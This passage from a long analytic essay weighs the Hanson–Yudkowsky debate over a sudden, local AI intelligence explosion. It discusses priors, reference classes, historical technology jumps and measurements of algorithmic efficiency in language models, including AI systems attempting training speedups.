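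Large likelihood ratios are common in daily life. The chance of any particular set of winning lottery numbers is one in many millions, yet a single newspaper report is enough to convince people, because misprints are rare. Weaker pieces of evidence can also combine into a large ratio. Four independent pieces that are each ten times likelier if foom is true than if it is false give a ratio of 10,000. Arguments for foom often aren't independent, though. For example, two of Yudkowsky's six reasons to expect undiscovered insights compare humans with chimpanzees, and if culture explains the difference between the species, both reasons lose most of their force.

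### Concepts that have worked before

Hanson based his low prior on the history of growth, in which dozens of factors had changed but only three jumps had followed. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he also wrote that an argument for treating AIs' ability to redesign themselves as exceptional should rely on concepts that a substantial research community has already found useful for related problems. For a broad rise in the world's capacity, he thought those concepts should come from the economics of growth, which has many formal models and a lot of data on what speeds or slows growth.

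Hanson was objecting to concepts such as "optimization power", Yudkowsky's term for a process's ability to produce results that would almost never happen by chance. Yudkowsky used it to compare natural selection, human thought and future AI. Hanson complained that no wider community had tested the concept on a variety of events. It is easy to invent a concept that makes one future event look inevitable, and nobody can show that the concept is wrong until they apply it to something they can check.

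Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's own comparisons relied on surface likeness. Hanson replied in 2008 that no likeness is deep or shallow in itself, and that a comparison is good if it provides insight for the purpose at hand. For example, a hammer and a mask may have the same texture and colors, which helps a decorator but not someone who has to carry the hammer around.

This is a sensible rule for most forecasts, and Hanson didn't make it absolute. He wanted the established concepts to come first only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". The rule's weakness is that economists tested those concepts while human brains did all the research. The concepts' past success is less informative about a world where human brains no longer do all of it.

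### Reference class tennis

Hanson called his method an outside view. The forecaster finds a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and expects a similar result without adjusting for what seems special about the new case. Psychologists have good evidence that this works for everyday plans. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

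Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, had already told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to AI to base a forecast on, whereas a student's next essay is much like the last. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he added that people choose different reference classes for AI and then have no way to settle which is right, which he called "reference class tennis". One reader had put the intelligence explosion among "beliefs in coming of a new world" and said that such beliefs had never come true. Hanson compared it to farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick deep changes in how complex things come into existence. He counted two such changes, the origin of life and the point at which people began designing things that natural selection never could.

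The table below gives illustrative priors for these three classes, calculated with Laplace's rule. The rule estimates the chance of success in the next case by adding one to the past successes and two to the past cases, then dividing the first sum by the second. The total of 10,000 failed prophecies is invented, and 100 is a guess at what Hanson meant by "many dozens" of factors.

| Reference class | Record | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 |
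| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prophecies of a new world | 0 of 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Factors that affect growth | 3 of 100 | 4% | 25 | 45% |
| Deep changes in how complex things arise | 2 of 2 | 75% | already above even | 98% |

With the same evidence, one person ends up almost certain that foom won't happen and another almost certain that it will. The prior in the middle row is for a jump in the world's growth, whether or not the jump is local. If one jump in five came from a single project, the prior for foom would be about 0.8%, close to what Hanson believed.

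None of these classes is a fair sample. Many of the prophecies had no mechanism behind them, and the class leaves out farming and industry, which transformed the world without anyone predicting them. Yudkowsky's class contains only changes that turned out to be enormous, so its record is perfect by definition. Hanson's class is the most reasonable, but nobody has a list of the factors, and the prior depends on how finely one divides them.

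The table also shows why a prior as low as 1 in 10,000 is hard to defend. Someone who gives the last class only a 1% chance of being the right comparison gets a prior of at least 0.75%, which is 75 times higher. An extremely low prior requires extreme confidence in the reference class, and nobody in this debate had good grounds for that confidence.

Hanson thought it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation, because his growth projection was one argument among many and he had kept discussing the others for years. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually do this, but said he had done it in the 2008 post with the projection.

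### Reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), argued that the right method depends on the problem:

- Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, because they know precisely how each part behaves.
- For a software project, which resembles many earlier projects, the past record is a better guide than anyone's detailed plan.
- For something new with different causes behind it, he recommended thinking through the causes, but predicting only a rough direction, and only where the arguments are lopsided. This is the "weak inside view".

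His 2013 report supported this approach with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that even a long-standing trend can fail once someone changes what produces it. Economists had noticed, for example, that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US central bank tried to use this pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted.

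Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. Suppose chip engineers could think a million times faster. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be very strange if they still needed eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips. Simply extending the old curve would ignore how much faster the engineers were thinking, which is the most important fact about the situation.

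*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 post, makes a related objection with a different example: whether one huge nuclear bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. Nobody would answer this by noting that past changes in the economy took years, but we can only know that the trend is irrelevant by thinking about what bombs do. There seems to be no rule for when extending a trend is appropriate. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic had no other basis for estimating rates and was only appealing to uncertainty.

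The weak inside view is strongest in Yudkowsky's argument about fast engineers. That argument is convincing, but it shows only that progress would speed up, which Hanson also expected. Foom also requires the rise to be sudden and to stay within one project. Yudkowsky's own rule lets him predict these things only if the arguments are lopsided, and his case for them relied on guesses about how hard improvements would be to find and share. He acknowledged in 2013 that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

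### Can ignorance predict a sudden rise?

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an argument that seems to need hardly any evidence. A television reporter asked a man about his chances of winning a new lottery, and he said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." He had treated winning and losing as equally likely, although only one combination of numbers wins and millions lose. "You won't win" sounds like a confident prediction, but it only corrects his mistake. Yudkowsky called such a statement an antiprediction.

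He thought the same applied to his claim that the rise of a self-improving AI would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. Times between a week and a century seem natural to people because they live at that pace, but they cover only 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> steps of a fast processor, a narrow part of all the possible speeds.

This depends on spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time, so that each tenfold increase gets an equal share. Using the logarithm of speed gives the same answer. It also depends on where the range begins and ends, as the table shows. The limits of one hour and 10,000 years are arbitrary, but no more so than the others.

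| How the probability is spread | Less than a week | A week to a century | More than a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of time, from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Logarithm of time, from one processor step to the age of the universe | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Logarithm of time, from an hour to 10,000 years | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| Time itself, from an hour to 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1% | 99% |
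| Speed, from an hour to 10,000 years | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

Each row is a way of claiming to know nothing, and together they support almost any conclusion. Changing only the limits makes the supposedly narrow range the most likely of the three. A lottery machine mixes the balls so that every combination is equally likely, but no similar process makes a rise of a microsecond as likely as one of a decade.

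The argument doesn't imply that the rise would take less than a week, because it is also consistent with a rise that takes more than a century. Yudkowsky responded that a faster AI would overtake any slow one. But a two-year project that starts five years earlier will still finish before a one-week project.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good example, as he intended, of how a modest claim can sound astonishing. It is also a good reason not to assume that AI will improve at a speed people find comfortable. Someone who gives a rise that takes less than a week a one-in-a-million chance should explain why, but the argument is no reason to think that such a rise is likely.

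### Thorstad's burden of proof

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest argument that the evidence falls short. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is close to foom, though it doesn't require modest hardware or a single winner. He considers it extraordinary, which he defines as having a low prior, so its defenders need very strong evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down:

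- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one, even after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a program's work can be speeded up without limit and the rest can't, the program never becomes more than ten times faster.
- Energy, materials and the laws of physics set limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
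- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

Thorstad then turns to the published arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a 10% rise in intelligence would lead to an even larger rise in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly better at designing machines than an average person but designed a computer when others designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same thing will keep happening through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom described ways an AI might improve quickly, such as training on a much larger library. Thorstad finds several of them plausible but thinks they show only that there will be some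 fast progress, not that it will continue all the way to superintelligence.

This criticism is right, and the problem is the same as the falling multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. Thorstad's example is a well-known model, published in 1960, that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion.

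Thorstad's other arguments are less secure. Yudkowsky had addressed the one about linear gains in 2013, eleven years before Thorstad made it, by listing cases in which more effort had produced very different kinds of returns. More computing power raises a chess program's rating by roughly equal steps, but better software had raised it too. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power. The world economy had grown exponentially along with the effort that went into it. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covered all these cases.

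Whether progress in chess counts as linear or exponential also depends on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and an extra 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is getting exponentially better odds. Thorstad is right that nobody has found a good unit for general intelligence, but this makes it just as hard to show that intelligence will grow slowly as to show that it will grow quickly.

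Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Byrnes thinks a simple learning algorithm could bring most of the rise with little further research, and his version of foom doesn't need a long chain of self-improvement. A bottleneck that limits a program to ten times its present speed would still allow an enormous change.

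Thorstad's claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" is too strong for his paper to support. He shows that two leading arguments for the hypothesis don't raise its probability far above the prior, but he doesn't work out what the prior is, so readers still have to choose a reference class to estimate it.

### How often has technology jumped?

The research group AI Impacts tried to find a better reference class by looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the heights of buildings to the strength of explosives. The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. For example, if something had been improving by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five,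 which is a jump of 95 years.

They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends. Most of the ten are in this table:

| Event | Record before | New record |
| --- | --- | --- |
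| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | structure 13 meters high | 62.5 meters |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | over a week for a short message | 16 hours for 98 words |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | shell about 1 mile up | 25 miles |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of the fastest liner | four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | twice as powerful as TNT, by weight | about 4,500 times |
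| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | 14 hours from Moscow to New York | 24 minutes |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | about 30 degrees above absolute zero | over 90 degrees |

The other three were the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the second transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimated that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, and that such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps.

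*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids this problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 with a big jump and guesses that about four of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That is roughly 10% of technologies over their whole history, and again about 0.1% a year. One person made these judgments quickly, but the two different methods gave similar rates, which is reassuring. With a prior of 10%, evidence only has to be nine times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false to bring the claim to even odds.

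But this would be a prior only for a jump in some measure of AI, a much weaker claim than foom. Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as size or speed, and meant little for the world as a whole. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products and only 0.7 for everything else. Even nuclear weapons, a jump of about 7,000 years, weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A foom would have to suddenly multiply everything people could do, and none of the ten events did that.

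Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold, which is how Yudkowsky thinks AI might surprise people. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were much faster than ships. People could have predicted this jump by following the progress of aircraft, but not by looking only at Atlantic crossings. Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the speed of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of speed, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

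Only two of the trends were about AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the accuracy of image recognition around the arrival of AlexNet in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, but two trends are too few to say much about AI in general.

### Christiano's case for continuity

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano explained why he expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. He argued that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world in a year, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so companies would use it widely and spend heavily to improve it. By the time the more powerful AI arrived, the world would already have changed a lot, and the new system would have strong competitors.

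Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees are similar to humans but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that AI companies, unlike natural selection, are trying to make AI useful, and are likely to find and sell whatever a partly finished design can do.

Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in a 2021 discussion that he and Christiano published. He agreed that there is always some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. For example, an hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost there but produced hardly any power. He asked for an example of a cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, or of chimpanzees who got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought a developer might have good reasons not to reveal what an early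 system could do.

These examples show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but Yudkowsky chose them for their suddenness, so they don't show that it is usually wrong. The AI Impacts data are more useful. Even among trends that researchers picked because they expected jumps, about 86% of the progress came from something other than large, robust jumps. This supports Christiano's view that continuity should be the default assumption, though there are many exceptions. His argument applies best to things that many people are working hard to improve. The Paris Gun may have exceeded earlier altitude records by so much partly because there was little demand for a gun that could fire 25 miles into the air.

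Continuous change could still be fast, since an economy that doubles every month is growing smoothly. Continuity mainly makes it less likely that the change would be a surprise, or that one project could get far ahead before anybody else noticed the technology was valuable.

### Believing a prediction and preparing for it

Someone can think foom is unlikely and still want people to prepare for it. In November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that some people should be thinking about how to create "friendly" machine intelligences, meaning ones that would be safe for humans. A few weeks later, when a reader brought up his estimate of less than 1%, he added that even a 1% risk is serious.

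Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that an AI will kill all eight billion people, and that some research would reduce that chance by a tenth. The research would save eight million lives on average, even though it would almost certainly turn out to have been unnecessary. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, it would still save 80,000. Preparing for an outcome can therefore be worthwhile even when its probability is far too low to justify believing it will happen.

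The value of preparing also depends on how much the preparation helps. If the research reduced a 1% risk by only a hundred-thousandth of its size, it would save 800 lives on average, and the same money might do more good elsewhere. Hanson later focused mostly on this issue. In 2023 he compared people trying to make future AI safe to people in 1500 trying to work out how to control the organizations and weapons of the twentieth century, who would have known too little to achieve anything. He recommended either saving the resources for later or improving control of existing organizations. He also criticized people who treat any tiny risk of a catastrophe as a reason to slow AI down a great deal.

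*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that the people who worry about AI usually put the risk at 5% or more, which isn't tiny, and that nobody in 1500 faced a technology that might cause extinction within a decade or two. The reply is reasonable if the danger is that close and that great, but Hanson doubts both. Thorstad is also concerned that belief in an intelligence explosion has helped move charitable money away from global health and development aid, where the benefits are much more certain.

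A sudden rise would be a particular problem for Hanson's advice to wait, because people might have no time to use what they had saved. The evidence that would justify spending more might arrive only days before it was too late. This is a good argument for some early research, especially research that would also be useful if AI improves slowly. Stopping AI development altogether would give up far more, so justifying it would require either a higher probability of disaster or better evidence that stopping would work.

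## How much a few algorithmic insights have contributed so far

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about undiscovered insights, they had to rely mostly on evolution, economic history and their own impressions of AI research. Language models now provide more direct evidence, because researchers can rerun old methods next to new ones and work out how much of the improvement came from a few ideas and how much compute those ideas needed before they helped.

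### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach the same level of performance. If a program needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach some score in 2025 and a newer one needs 10<sup>23</sup>, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to image recognition and found that by 2019, programs could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, with 1/44 of the compute.

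For language models, the fixed level is often a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months. That is a gain of about three times a year and 22,000 times over the whole period.

Later estimates differ a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Its main method gives an efficiency gain of about six times a year. In February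 2026 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who also led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence and guessed that efficiency was rising about tenfold a year once all stages of training were included.

| What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range given | Gain if it lasted seven years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | | 44 times |
| GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times | | 700 times |
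| Loss of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 2,200 times |
| Score on many combined tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 280,000 times |
| Ho's guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 10 million times |

These estimates measure different things. The 700-fold figure is for time on fixed hardware, so it includes programming tricks that use more of the chips' capacity. If we count only arithmetic operations, efficiency for the same target rose about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Ho's tenfold figure is for recent models and includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems.

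The data are also poor, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. It is much more likely that Grok 4 used compute wastefully than that efficiency improves fivefold every month, which would multiply it by about 240 million in a year. Ho also acknowledges a serious problem with his 2024 study, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, progress could be several times slower.

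The changes researchers made seem too small for efficiency to have grown tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are transformers, the type of neural network that nearly all language models use, and Ho didn't think they looked different enough to explain such a large gain.

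### Two changes and a long tail

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where the 22,000-fold gain came from. The researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training). Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

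Few of the parts improved efficiency by as much as a factor of two, and many improved it by less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped. The separate results, multiplied together, implied that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older type called an LSTM, but when the team compared the two directly, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding rough estimates from other research for better data and other changes the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

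They then trained networks of different sizes and found most of the missing gain. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute if the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that, with compute C, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C<sup>−a</sup> for the transformer and C<sup>−b</sup> for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C<sup>a/b</sup>, so the transformer's advantage grows as C<sup>a/b − 1</sup>. For example, if a is a third larger than b, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the advantage ten times as large.

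Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimated these gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
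| All together | about 3,400 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold gains would each get half the credit for a hundredfold gain. The change in the middle row corrected mistaken advice from a team at OpenAI, which in 2020 had told developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

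The estimate for transformers is shaky because it extends the LSTM's curve across about five orders of magnitude, over which small errors in the slope make a big difference. It is somewhat reassuring that the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. Ho's total is also 6.5 times as large as this one. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

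### Few insights, but a lot of compute

This evidence favors Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's on how unequal algorithmic insights are. One change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain, and dozens of later refinements add little. Hanson wrote in 2011 that he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and the transformer seems to be a clear counterexample. He could fairly answer that the transformer wasn't a single insight. Researchers had been using attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on earlier words, in translation programs since 2014, and the transformer combined it with several other known techniques.

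The same evidence counts against the claim that foom needs only modest hardware, because the big gains went to those who could afford big training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of algorithmic progress brought only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from better chips in the same time.

But a single graphics card can perform far more than 10<sup>16</sup> operations. At full speed, an RTX 4090 does that many in two minutes and 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> in about ten hours. The larger figure is roughly the compute of a notable model in 2017, according to the trend the team used, and at that level they estimated the transformer's advantage at 77 times. So a hobbyist with the right idea could have recognized its value. But the card would need five years to reach the 2023 level, and an idea whose benefits appear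 only at a much larger scale could look worthless in a small test, so a hobbyist who discovered it might discard it.

Growth in compute can also look like a series of discoveries. If companies stopped changing the transformer and only trained larger ones every year, their efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It wouldn't rise when measured against an earlier transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less inside AI companies, which probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his example with made-up numbers, correcting for the growth in compute lowers the yearly gain from a factor of about 3 to 2.5. How much this weakens the case for AI that keeps improving itself on fixed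 hardware depends on what the companies measure, which they haven't published.

Byrnes draws a different lesson in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to model size, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers who adopt a new approach soon get close to its limit. If his brain-like algorithm exists, its inventors wouldn't need thousands of person-years to make it efficient, and they could soon turn a working version into a very powerful one.

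That is a reasonable inference about Byrnes's kind of foom, but it weakens the case for Yudkowsky's. An AI that rewrites its own code needs plenty of room for improvement, and if people quickly find most of the gains an approach allows, the AI will soon need another idea as good as the transformer. Research on language models has produced one idea that good in over a decade. Perhaps an AI would find them faster, but the record of small refinements gives little reason to think that such refinements could make a program a thousand times better.

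The benefits of these insights also spread beyond the groups that found them. Google researchers published the transformer, the biggest insight in the field so far, in 2017. Competitors built on it, OpenAI most successfully, and Google got hardly any lasting lead from it.

### Better data

Many of the gains came from giving the models better text, rather than from architecture or training methods. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations for each model, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

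At the largest size, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the old recipe to the new one helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they equal about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or nearly a doubling each year.

The 2019 collection contained about nine billion pieces of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections draw on the whole internet and filter it more cleverly, for instance by training a second program to predict which pages will improve a model.

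This result and that of Gundlach and colleagues, who gave most of the credit to an architecture, could both be right. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest change had happened before their comparison began. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the choice of text. One new architecture may have brought an enormous gain, with most of the improvement after that coming from data.

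OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. Nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about a 600th as much. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold reduction into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code that uses the chips more fully. These factors are guesses that he chose to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

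The importance of data supports Hanson's emphasis on content, and companies now pay billions of dollars for practice tasks and text written by experts. But a method for filtering the whole internet can be a short program. A small team could copy it, though the team would still need the internet's worth of text that other people wrote.

Some gains from data also depend on somebody else's compute. In distillation, a small model is trained on the output of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore helps a small team approach the performance of leading models with little compute, but does little to help it surpass them.

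The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity, so it gains more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can absorb almost anything. They also think efficiency understates the value of work on architecture, much of which keeps huge training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Without that work, companies couldn't have used the extra compute.

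### A small program on eight chips

The closest thing to a public test of small code on modest hardware is a race to train a language model as fast as possible. It began in May 2024 with a version of NanoGPT, another of Karpathy's programs, whose original code was a few hundred lines long. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text. Anyone can enter, and the winning code is public.

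The first run took 45 minutes. By April 2026 the contestants had cut this to less than a minute and a half, about 33 times as fast. At the price Karpathy paid for nanochat, renting the chips for that long costs about 60 cents. Because the text never changes, better data can't explain any of the improvement.

It took 82 successive records to get there. An analysis of the first 77, which made training 31 times as fast, found that techniques copied directly from published research or existing software contributed a factor of 6.7. One contestant, for example, gained 30% by switching to a newly released software tool. Adapting known ideas contributed another factor of 3, and ideas invented for the race contributed a factor of only 1.6. The most important invention was Muon, an optimizer from early in the race that developers of much larger models, including China's Kimi K2, have since adopted.

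Once contestants had used up most of the known techniques, progress became very even. From the 19th record on they cut the time by another 57%, and no single change contributed more than 8%. Each 1% took about 16 hours of human effort, according to rough estimates from interviews and the code. At that rate, doubling the speed takes around 1,100 hours, and the hours needed per 1% didn't noticeably rise over the last doubling. In total the contestants spent roughly 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year, not counting the research they borrowed.

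So a small group can make a short program vastly more efficient without much money, as foom requires. But the improvement came in dozens of small steps, mostly from a wider community, much as Hanson would have predicted. The race is also a poor test of whether there are deep insights, because an idea that helps only on a much larger scale could never win it. And contestants learned to reach the same level of performance sooner rather than to make a smarter model, and that level was unimpressive by 2020.

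### Letting AI do the work

Foom needs an AI that can find such improvements itself. By April 2026, four of the records were credited to AI systems working with people. One of these systems found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more systematic test. It started six models from the 78th record, when training took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days with 32 H100 chips. METR compared them with people using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an AI. On a smaller budget, the AI may achieve more than a person would for the same money, but it tends to run out of ideas sooner.

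The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, found no real improvement, only random variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Gains of that size are worth one or two typical human contributions. The race's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the models' ideas and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading text, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

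The dollar figures depend heavily on METR's guess that people need $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. If they need $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The models also used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up most of the cost.

A gain of 1.5% for up to $10,000 is far from a takeoff, but the two older models gained nothing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for this sort of research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The July result came from models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so it does not establish a limit.

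### Algorithms and compute at the frontier

Leading companies know much more about their own efficiency than outsiders do, and in December 2026 Anthropic published some of this information. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the losses of the company's models back to 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the lead author of the 2020 advice on model size that Chinchilla corrected.

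Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is less than five times as many as GPT-4 needed in 2023, and the Claude models are far more capable. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A commenter there added that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

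According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan said algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in ability over the past few years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

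These statements are consistent if the final run costs much less than working out what to run. A company may try thousands of ideas, and the cost of the final run doesn't include the failed ones. Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take ten thousand chips almost four months at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. Kaplan's figures are good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of hardware, but the people who found those methods had plenty of it to work with.

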